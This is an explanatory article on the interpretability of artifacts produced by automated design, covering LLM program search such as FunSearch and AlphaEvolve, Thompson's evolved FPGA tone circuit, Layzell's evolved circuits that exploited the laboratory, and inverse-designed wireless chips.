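# How interpretable are artifacts produced by automated design and optimization

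## What it means to understand something a machine designed

Automated design produces an artifact through a search that proposes candidates, scores them and builds on the best. The artifact is the finished product, such as a circuit, a chip layout, a computer program, a neural network architecture or a mathematical proof. People set up the search and choose what earns a high score, but they do not choose the details of the result, and afterwards there may be nobody who can explain them. *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) traces the practice to the 1960s, when researchers in the United States and Germany began to solve optimisation problems with procedures modelled on natural selection. Genetic programming extended the idea to complete programs in the 1990s. Since 2023, large language models have written many of the candidates.

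### The design loop

The loop has four steps: propose a candidate, score it, keep it if it does well, and vary the survivors to get new candidates. The test or scoring function in the second step, called the evaluator, determines which candidates survive. Methods differ mainly in where the new candidates come from.

In evolutionary search, a computer keeps a population of candidates, each coded as a string of symbols. It copies high-scoring candidates more often than low-scoring ones, splices pairs together and changes a few symbols at random. The random changes don't depend on the artifact's purpose, so only the score guides the search.

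Reinforcement learning replaces random changes with proposals from a trained neural network. The network builds each candidate through a series of moves and receives a reward based on the result. Training makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely, so most of what the search retains is in the network's weights. AlphaTensor, Google DeepMind's system for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, worked this way. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it a specialist, because its developers built it around that one problem.

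Language models allow a more general proposer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a person supplies a scoring function and usually a program skeleton with one part left open. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of that part from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and puts them into a prompt in order of score. The language model writes the next version. The evaluator runs it, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score. The published results took around a million samples from the model. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, works the same way. The model's weights stay fixed, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains,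 so any information gained about the problem during the search is held in the stored programs.

A specification states precisely what the artifact must do, so that someone can check the artifact against it. It is easily confused with an evaluator, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the word "specification" for the scoring function itself. The two sometimes coincide, but often the evaluator tests only a sample of cases. For a sorting program, the specification is that for every list of whole numbers, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. An evaluator might score the share of ten thousand random lists that the program sorts correctly, and a program that fails on longer lists could still get full marks. The specification can also be the wrong one. A software course at the University of Washington (2022) teaches students to separate verification, which is checking whether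 a program meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it meets the user's needs.

### Design by decomposition

An engineer who designs a circuit by hand works differently from an evolutionary search because of human limits. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) describes a chip that an evolutionary search wired up to tell two tones apart. To design such a circuit on paper, he writes, a person would need the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, at every stage of the work. Because that is impractical, Thompson says, designers break the system into smaller parts that they can understand one at a time, and restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand the interactions as well. They then repeat this at higher levels, using the finished parts as building blocks.

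Digital electronics shows how restricting a design can make it easier to understand. A logic gate is physically a few transistors with continuously varying voltages, but designers can treat it as a device that outputs 0 or 1. This simplified description, an abstraction, lets them ignore the voltages, but it holds only while they avoid certain ways of connecting gates. Repeating this simplification several times gives a functional decomposition, an account of the system as parts that each do a nameable job and interact in limited ways.

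Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* describes how programmers develop explanations while they build. A programmer gets something working, splits it into functions, gives each a short, accurate description, and builds further on top. The descriptions and the code develop together, and the programmer can reject code that works but is hard to describe simply. Flint uses "search" to mean construction without this factoring step. Search proceeds by trial and error, regardless of whether a person could understand what is being tried.

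### What a score rewards

Van Stein and colleagues write an evaluator for algorithms as a function *B*(*A*, *F*) that takes an algorithm *A* and a set of test problems *F* and returns one number, which the search tries to maximise. That number depends only on how *A* performs on *F*. If a tidy program and a tangled one perform equally well, they get the same value, and the search doesn't favour either. It then ends up with tangled programs because there are more of them. Flint observes that very few syntactically valid Python programs would pass a code review.

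Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether selecting for shorter connections makes evolved networks more modular. They evolved small neural networks that received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to indicate whether a target pattern was present on both sides. The obvious way to divide the task is to judge each half separately and then combine the results. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In another set, it also favoured shorter connections, though only a quarter of the time. The researchers measured modularity with *Q*, a standard quantity based on the best division of a network into clusters, which compares the number of connections inside those clusters with the number expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, *Q* was 0.18 for networks selected on performance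 alone and 0.42 for networks also selected for shorter connections. The inputs from the left and right halves fell into separate clusters in 56 per cent of the runs that favoured shorter connections and in none of the runs that didn't.

Good modular solutions were available with or without a connection cost. Clune and colleagues mapped the best networks they could find at each level of modularity and cost, and perfect scores appeared throughout the map, so selecting for performance alone did not favour modular networks. The connection cost did not hurt performance either, since the median network with it answered every pattern correctly and the median network without it got 98 per cent. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reported follow-up simulations with the same result for modules nested inside modules. Without a connection cost, networks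 did not become hierarchical even when the task was. Thompson had similarly thought the absence of modules in the tone circuit unsurprising, because nothing in the way the search encoded circuits favoured them.

These networks are tiny, and a cluster of connections does not necessarily have a function that a person could name. Clune and colleagues tested for such functions more directly by looking for pairs of nodes in which one output exactly the right answers for the left half and the other did so for the right half, which is what a person inspecting the network would hope to find. They found such pairs in only 39 per cent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one.

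### Readable, interpretable, verified

People who say they understand an artifact may mean that it is readable, interpretable or verified. An artifact is readable if its form lets a trained person follow its steps. It is interpretable if a trained person who studies it can correctly predict what it will do and say why it works. It is verified if proof, exhaustive checking or testing has shown that it meets its specification, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Legibility is a general word for how readable and interpretable an artifact is.

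Much of the literature does not distinguish the first two. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) calls programs from AlphaEvolve interpretable because each is a human-readable Python function built from known scientific concepts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they mean easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, which is a low standard. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) used a higher standard in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, which examines packing rules written by a language model. They took it from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), a paper about choosing examples that help people understand a dataset. Under this standard, a method is interpretable when its users can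 "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will produce.

The word "efficiently" matters because anyone with patience can predict a readable program's output by working through it by hand, which amounts to running it. Herrmann and Pallez asked whether someone looking at a rule could have foreseen that it would beat the standard method. That goes beyond predicting single outputs and comes close to asking for a reason. A definition by Miller, which the survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists next to Kim's, is directly about reasons. It concerns how well a person can understand the cause of a decision.

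A small invented task shows that each of the three properties can occur without the other two. For every whole number from 0 to 255, the artifact must output "yes" if the number is a multiple of three and "no" otherwise. Suppose a search produces a program that multiplies the number by 171, takes the remainder after division by 256, and outputs "yes" if the remainder is at most 86. This program is readable, since its steps are easy to follow, but it lacks the other two properties. Few trained readers could say why it multiplies by 171, and it is wrong for the number 2, which gives a remainder of exactly 86 and so a "yes".

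Suppose next that a search configures a chip for the same task and produces a file of two thousand bits in a format the manufacturer never published. Nobody can read the file or explain how the circuit works. An engineer feeds in all 256 numbers and gets the right answer each time. As long as the chip's answers do not depend on earlier inputs, this test verifies the chip, even though it is neither readable nor interpretable.

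Now take another chip with an equally unreadable file. The engineer measures signals inside it and works out that the circuit adds up the decimal digits of the number and outputs "yes" if the sum is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15. She can predict and explain every answer, including the wrong ones. The chip outputs "no" for 99, 189 and 198 because their digits add up to 18. This chip is interpretable, even though its file is unreadable and it fails its specification.

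Changing the 86 in the first program to 85 makes it correct for all 256 numbers. A computer can confirm this instantly, but explaining it takes longer. Three times 171 is 513, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 256, so multiplying by 171 undoes multiplying by three. For any multiple of three up to 255, the remainder is therefore a third of the original number, which is at most 85. No two inputs share a remainder, and the multiples of three account for every remainder from 0 to 85, so all the other numbers must give remainders above 85. Interpretability depends partly on what the reader already knows, since the same program can be clear to someone who knows this arithmetic and baffling to someone who doesn't.

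Verification lets a person predict that an artifact will behave as its specification requires, but not how it will behave in conditions the specification leaves out. If the specification for the verified chip doesn't cover high temperatures, the engineer can't use the verification to predict what the chip will do when it gets hot.

How much verification can establish also depends on the method. The networks of Clune and colleagues could receive only 256 patterns, and the evaluator tried every one, so a perfect score proved that a network was correct on all possible inputs, even if it had no discernible parts. Most artifacts have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* suggests running AlphaEvolve's algorithms on random instances and comparing the output with standard results, which catches common errors but can miss rare ones. Flint imagines a neural network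 that has sorted every test list correctly, and would not deploy it where one mistake would kill people. Flint would want to take the network apart and understand it piece by piece, arguing that tests alone can justify trust only in simple artifacts. That conclusion seems too strong where a proof is available, because a machine can check a proof that covers every input, and the person who relies on it need not know how the artifact works.

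### Two opposed expectations

People often expect freer and stronger search to yield less legible designs. Thompson's reasoning supports this expectation. He argues that the constraints that make a circuit tractable for a person also rule out much of what the hardware can do, so a search without them can find more efficient circuits that no designer would draw. Van Stein and colleagues make a similar complaint about current systems that use language models, which they say rarely reveal why a generated algorithm works or which of its components matter. *ResearchEVO* (2026), a paper on a competing system, describes AlphaEvolve's best-known result in matrix multiplication as a set of coefficients whose optimality no human can explain. Rivals have an interest in making this criticism, and whether the coefficients are optimal is a separate question from whether they multiply matrices correctly.

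Legibility may instead depend on the language and constraints the search works in. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for short programs that generate a solution, whereas older methods search for the solution itself. One of these programs generates a mathematical object of more than 200,000 vectors in a few lines. They also expected a model trained on human code to write code with human traits, a bias that traditional genetic programming lacks. Natural selection offers a larger precedent for legible designs. *Book Review*, on Uri Alon's textbook about biological circuits, describes how its writer once saw no reason why organisms should contain structure that people can understand, but changed position largely because Alon's book documents so much of it. Legibility might also be added after the search. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026)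 leaves a problem-solving model fixed and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. This did not reduce accuracy, though larger studies with human readers remain to be done.

Some evidence fits both views. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* evolves programs to model how people and language models play a repeated game, then analyses the simplest programs that fit the data well rather than the best-fitting ones. The programs are readable because of the programming language they are written in, but the last gains in fit make them more complex.

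The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because making a search freer, by removing constraints, is different from making it stronger, by giving it more candidates to try. Both camps can accept that a search without constraints will tend to produce stranger artifacts. They disagree about what happens when computing power grows while the language and the penalties stay the same. One camp expects the extra candidates to lead to increasingly odd artifacts, and the other expects the results to stay about as legible as the language allows. Clune and colleagues kept the number of generations equal and changed only the penalty on connections, so their result supports the second expectation but doesn't test the effect of a stronger search.

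## An evolved circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson evolved his tone circuit on a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of small cells. Bits in its memory set what each cell computes and how it connects to its neighbours, so loading different bits turns the same chip into a different circuit. Thompson's computer loaded every candidate onto the chip and scored its measured output, rather than a simulation. Nobody had evolved an FPGA configuration this way before. The finished circuit was small enough to study cell by cell, and in 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a detailed attempt to explain it. They worked out most of the mechanism but never identified the physical effect that lets the circuit measure time.

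### The experiment

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. A square wave jumps between a high and a low voltage, so the input stayed high for 500 microseconds at a time with the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds with the 10 kHz tone. The output was supposed to go to 5 volts as soon as one of the tones was present and to 0 volts for the other.

Telling the two tones apart is easy for an engineer who can use a clock, which gives a regular signal to count against, or a resistor and capacitor, which together charge at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit was limited to 100 cells, a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, so passing through all 100 would take only about half a microsecond, a hundredth of the time the faster tone stays high in each cycle.

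Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones from parents picked by rank, giving the best string twice as many expected offspring as the middle-ranked one. It spliced parents together with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

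To score a candidate, the computer played it ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator, which is an analogue circuit that adds up voltage over time, gave one reading per burst. The score was

fitness = | *k*₁*R*₁ − *k*₂*R*₂ | / 10

where *R*₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone, *R*₂ is the sum for the 10 kHz tone, *k*₁ is 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ is 1/30,527.973. A high score required a large difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The vertical bars discard the sign, so either tone could be the one that produced the high output.

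The constants correct for a small difference in the readings from a plain wire between input and output, which were about 0.7 per cent higher for the slow tone than for the fast one. Without the correction, this difference gave the wire a score that the search could not improve on. Earlier attempts had failed because their evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise the score.

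Testing each candidate on ten half-second bursts takes 5 seconds, so a generation of 50 takes 250 seconds, and 5,000 generations take 1.25 million seconds, or about fourteen and a half days. Thompson reports that the whole run took two to three weeks, including a little time for calculating and saving data for later analysis.

None of the first 50 candidates could do the task, and the best of them put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, with a ripple on top that was faster than the cells can switch between 0 and 1. By generation 1,100 it gave an almost steady output for the slow tone, but by generation 1,400 that behaviour had given way to a stranger one. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, apart from rare spikes that disappeared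 around generation 4,100. He took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the finished artifact.

The strange waveforms arose because the search did not follow the design rules that keep the logic-gate abstraction valid. Signals need time to settle, so digital designers allow loops, in which a cell's output affects its own input, to operate only at set moments. The search had no such restriction, and any useful transistor behavior raised a circuit's score.

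### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson began his analysis by looking for parts he could ignore. He traced every path through wires and cells that reached the output and dropped everything else, which left about half of the cells and wires. He kept connections that a cell's logical function should have made irrelevant, because nobody knew how the cells behave in continuous feedback loops.

Thompson then used ablation to find the largest set of cells that could all be held constant at once without changing the circuit's behaviour. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1 and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Because the scores were noisy, the program used longer tests than the search had. Even so, it missed the effect of some cells in the top left corner, because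 clamping any one of them made too little difference to detect, although clamping all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson settled these cases himself by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

This left 32 cells that matter. Some of them have no wired path to the output, so the tracing step had already discarded them. Clamping most of these unconnected cells only adds stray pulses to the output or slightly delays its response. One cell at the bottom right has two active connections passing through it, but the value it computes goes nowhere. Clamping that value still badly disrupts the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affect their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Neither influence appears in the configuration, so reading all 1,800 bits would reveal every connection in the circuit but not every cell it depends on.

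### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the search, the temperature of the chip's case was about 31°C, ±5°C. At 31°C, the finished circuit outputs a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, and it alternates rapidly between the two levels for frequencies in between. Both tones are well clear of this boundary. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. These changes shifted the boundary up or down in frequency until it reached one of the tones, and the output for that tone then pulsed briefly to the wrong level. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which the search had taken place.

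Retellings tend to describe the circuit as more fragile than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. The circuit did evolve in those conditions, but just outside its temperature range it made occasional errors and kept working.

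Retellings have also exaggerated how much the circuit depends on one piece of silicon. Chips of the same model differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and Thompson himself noted that the circuit might not work on another chip. To investigate, he loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the best circuit again lost some of its score and another worked perfectly.

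Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or even on another area of the same chip. But Thompson and Layzell later reported that its performance was merely degraded on a different chip of the same model, and the 7 per cent loss contradicts the claim about another area of the same chip.

To remedy this, Thompson planned to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all these conditions. Layzell thought this was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits without imposing design rules in advance, but wondered whether it would stop the search from finding useful physical effects. The plan would make circuits more reliable without requiring anyone to know which property of the silicon they depend on, so it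 would not make them easier to understand.

### The 1999 analysis

Because an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with distinct functions, Thompson and Layzell began with narrower questions than usual. These were questions an engineer would need answered, especially whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. Testing during the search could not show this, because each test lasted only five seconds and some systems with feedback behave normally for a long time, then change abruptly with no outside cause.

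They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was partly false, and drew the corresponding logic diagram. It contained several unrestricted loops, so it could not capture everything the circuit did. But in many of the gates, one input could make the others irrelevant. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C. Whenever the circuit's input went high, a cascade of these gates broke all the loops in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in those two parts settled to a fixed value and held it until the input next went low.

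Part C, which supplies the circuit's output, has a loop that stays closed while the input is high. A signal takes about 9 nanoseconds to travel around the loop and is inverted an even number of times, so a 0 remains a 0 and a 1 remains a 1. Such a loop can sometimes oscillate, so it was the only place where activity could continue while the input was high. Thompson and Layzell inspected the output closely and found that it was static too, changing only when the input fell.

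They then tried single pulses, which the search had never used. A short pulse switched the output high, and a long one switched it low again. In both cases the output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and the length of the low gaps between pulses made no difference. The circuit did this for pulses of 50,000 and 500,000 nanoseconds, even though none of its gates appeared to do anything during a pulse after the first 20 nanoseconds.

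Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. A chip of this kind draws more power when its internal voltages are changing, and during the pulse its power consumption fell to the resting level. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. This sometimes disturbed the circuit or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity during the pulse. Finally, they built a detector from two cells on the chip to catch spikes too short to show up at a pin, and it detected none.

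Two attempts to reproduce the circuit elsewhere failed. A computer simulation never distinguished the pulses, even across a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, although it confirmed that the circuit settles within a few tens of nanoseconds. A version built from separate multiplexer chips, the kind of switch that makes up the FPGA's gates, did not work either. Both copies had the same logic as the original, and the second also imitated its relative delays. Some property of the FPGA that neither copy included must therefore have carried the information about pulse length.

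They also used the history of the search as evidence, going back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations that separated them made changes such as switching the source of an input that a cell's function did not use. Such changes have no effect in the logic diagram, but in the chip they produced the first trace of the ability that the search went on to refine.

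Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit, which let them explain most of its operation. When the input falls, the loops in A can run again, and how they start to oscillate depends on how long the pulse was. B and C convert this difference, which appears in the first 100 nanoseconds, into a steady high or low output. C then holds that level while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated this stage.

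The conversion depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C. The puzzling cells with no wired path to the output all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with these cells on the chip, so the cells' role is to fine-tune the delays.

One step remained unexplained. Something in the chip changes slowly during the pulse, while all the gates are static, and determines how A begins to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating spikes, slow patterns produced by two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, metastability (in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1) and components warming themselves up. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance was charging or discharging, but said they could not be sure. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, later called it a subtle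 analogue property that was "possibly parasitic capacitance". Retellings that attribute the timing to electromagnetic coupling misapply one of Thompson's early suggestions, which was about the unconnected cells.

Thompson and Layzell could still conclude that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. The circuit returns to a stable logic state each time the input goes high, which happens a thousand times a second with a 1 kHz tone. Any abnormal activity that built up slowly would have to persist through all of those resets.

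This is a strong argument about the circuit's own dynamics, and it does not depend on knowing what the timing effect is. It covers less than a proof would, because it does not rule out failures caused by ageing components, and the logic values that the reset restores do not include the slow effect that times the pulses.

The analysis also made the circuit partly interpretable. Its readers can predict how the circuit will respond to an isolated pulse or an odd pattern of gaps, and can explain why the unconnected cells matter. They still cannot predict how well the circuit will work on a particular new chip, because that may depend on the property that nobody identified.

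### Circuits that used the laboratory

Layzell wanted evolved circuits that were easier to analyze. Measuring instruments cannot reach most of an FPGA's interior, so he built a board on which a computer could connect plug-in components through about 1,500 electronic switches. A probe could reach every point in the circuit. One of the first circuits he evolved on the board was a NOT gate, which gives a low output for a high input and vice versa.

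The gate worked almost perfectly, although the search had not connected it to the 0-volt line and it should not have worked without that connection. The missing path ran through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged it. Removing one of the gate's two transistors had no apparent effect, and the other was operating in reverse. Bird and Layzell report that they reproduced the behaviour in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The gate broke the normal rules of design as thoroughly as the tone circuit did, but people could explain it because they could reach the relevant part and model it.

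The board's best-known product came from a harder task, which was to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kHz without a capacitor to set the timing. Bird and Layzell explain that random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so the evaluator also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably, but were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. A printed track on the board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial.

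The paper reports that the radio circuits' signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency, so the circuits did not meet the specification of a stable 25 kHz output. They scored well because the evaluator rewarded amplification and sampled the output for only two milliseconds, over which the signals were steady enough. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) presents a more impressive result, a circuit that "cheated" by using a computer's hum instead of building feedback loops to reach the desired frequency.

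The oscillators that did reach the target were harder to explain than the radios. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation did not oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find. Bird and Layzell suspected that the board's electronic switches were involved, but they could probe the switches only at their ends, even though the board was designed for analysis.

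Some oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After the computer reloaded such a circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, provided that the computer set the switches in their original order. This suggested to Bird and Layzell that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a leftover charge. Evolved circuits can also make use of heat. *Evolution in Materio*, a review of work that exploits the physics of materials, describes a logic gate evolved by Thompson and a colleague, Wasshuber. They assumed a temperature of 340 millikelvin, which is too hot for the single-electron transistors in the design, and the search produced a gate that used the resulting thermal noise.

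Bird and Layzell acknowledge that constraining the search would make its circuits more transparent, but they argue that it would also sacrifice the possible benefits of unconventional designs. Their example is the radio, a sensor for something the experimenters had not set out to detect. Someone who only wanted an oscillator would have less reason to give up transparency for such designs.

### Repeating the experiment on later chips

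Research of this kind almost stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included Thompson's chip. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) attributes much of this to changes in file formats. Xilinx had documented what each configuration bit in the XC6200 did, but manufacturers moved to undocumented and encrypted formats, and a search cannot usefully alter bits whose meaning is unknown. In 2015, two engineers removed this obstacle for one cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, by reverse-engineering its format.

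Whitley and colleagues repeated another of Thompson's tasks, using 96 blocks of an iCE40 to evolve an oscillator without a clock. It hit its target frequency during the search but afterwards drifted by as much as 100 Hz. They then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, far from the original chip's frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. The popular idea that an evolved circuit fails on any other chip fits this oscillator much better than the tone circuit.

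Some variation between chips is normal. Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple ring of gates by hand, and it ran on all four chips, at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. The team confirmed that evolved circuits still depend on the chip and its surroundings, but left the explanation of how to later work.

Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan repeated the tone experiment in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022). They mapped the structure of Thompson's chip onto an iCE40 and evolved a circuit that tells tones apart. Their approach allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier ones. Speed matters because a single experiment can need 250,000 reconfigurations, as they note in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022). Thompson's 50 candidates over 5,000 generations give the same number. At the 3.5 seconds per upload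 that Whitley and colleagues reported, that many uploads would take about ten days, not counting testing.

Other chips allow fast changes without access to the whole configuration. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) evolves networks on a Xilinx Zynq, an FPGA that lets a computer rewrite the function of individual cells while the rest of the circuit stays in place. Its tasks differ from Thompson's, and training takes hours to days. Faster hardware makes circuits like these quicker to produce, but it does little to shorten the kind of analysis that Thompson and Layzell did by hand, one signal at a time.

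## Wireless chips and physics experiments designed backwards from the goal

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals for phones, satellites and car radar. They combine transistors with metal structures that filter, split or radiate electromagnetic waves. Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, calls these chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in the university's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). An engineer picks a known type of structure, simulates it, adjusts its dimensions and tries again. In inverse design, the engineer instead specifies how the structure should behave, and a search looks for a shape that behaves that way.

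Sengupta's group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras drew wide attention to the method in December 2024, when they described a set of chips in *Nature Communications*. The chips' metal patterns looked random, and Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them." Physicists who used inverse design for gravitational-wave detectors also got strange-looking results, but they explained some of them.

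### Searching over patterns of metal

The search divides a flat area into a grid of square pixels, each either metal or empty. The engineer states the target as a set of scattering parameters, which describe how much of a wave entering one port (a connection point) comes back, how much leaves through each other port, and how far its phase shifts. In *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)* (2025), for example, the target for a filter was to pass at least 79 per cent of the power at wanted frequencies and at most 3 per cent at unwanted ones.

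Even a coarse grid allows too many patterns to try them all. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, used 15 by 15 pixels, which gives 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Simulating the electromagnetic field takes about 24 seconds per pattern, too slow for a search that must evaluate a great many. So they simulated 77,000 random patterns, which took 129 hours, and trained a neural network to predict a pattern's scattering parameters from its image. An evolutionary search then used the network's fast predictions to score its candidates.

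The Princeton and IIT Madras team worked in much the same way. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, their evolutionary search scored 4,000 patterns per round and designed a structure 300 micrometres square in about six minutes, compared with 21 days for traditional methods.

A search that keeps the patterns with the best predicted scores tends to pick ones that the network has overrated. The network's average error on random patterns is a poor guide to its error on the winning pattern, because the search doesn't choose the winner at random. Engineers can guard against this by running the winner through the slow simulator before they have it made.

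Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California do not use a predictor. Gruet (2026) describes their program in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. The program starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral and flips pixels at random on up to seven layers of metal. It runs a full simulation after each change and undoes any change that does not improve performance. Chenna calculates that simulating enough examples to train a network for these multilayer designs would take decades.

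### What the Princeton team made and measured

The team designed antennas, filters, power splitters and resonators on grids from 10 by 10 to 25 by 25 pixels, each pixel 20 micrometres wide, but had only a handful manufactured. MathWorks, whose software the team used, reproduces a figure of these chips in its post *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* The chips include passive structures, which contain no transistors, and a complete amplifier, all made in a standard industrial process. The measured chips performed much as the network had predicted.

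Sengupta's group had already published detailed measurements of an amplifier with a pixelated output structure. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) gives its working range as 30 to 94 GHz, which is very wide for one amplifier. Across that range, its maximum output ranged from about 47 to 89 milliwatts, and it converted 16 to 24.7 per cent of the power it drew into added signal power.

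How often the designs failed is less clear. Princeton's press release, reprinted in Wireless Design Online as *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), acknowledges that the system can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones and quotes Sengupta on "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct", but it gives no failure rate. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* goes further and reports that many of the designs did not work.

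The group has since extended the method to choosing the circuit as well as the shape of the metal. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises an article in which Sengupta describes a system that learned by playing against itself and a generative model that produces a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes.

### Unexplained shapes with known behaviour

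Sengupta's full sentence was "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", and Live Science quoted only the first half. The sentence doesn't report the result of an investigation, and the release doesn't describe anyone trying and failing to work out how a particular structure operates. The release does say that there are more possible layouts than atoms in the universe. That explains why nobody can examine all of them, but it doesn't show that nobody could understand one.

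The engineers at Southern California are more explicit, and Chenna told Gruet that they currently have no explanation for why their geometries work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his own. That is harder to explain than how a design works, because someone could follow a signal through a structure and still not know why no conventional structure does as well.

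The shapes are hard to explain in the usual way. In a conventional filter, an engineer can identify a side branch of metal, called a stub, and say which frequencies it blocks. A single pixel has no such function. It affects the pixels it touches and, because electric fields cross the gaps, nearby pixels it doesn't touch.

The behaviour at the ports is much better known. Simulations of pixelated metal agree well with measurements, unlike the simulation of Thompson's tone circuit, which never distinguished the tones. In *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)*, the predictions of a simulator with no trained network agree with those of a commercial field solver and with measurements of real filters. Engineers can calculate what the structure will do from its complete pattern and the properties of its materials.

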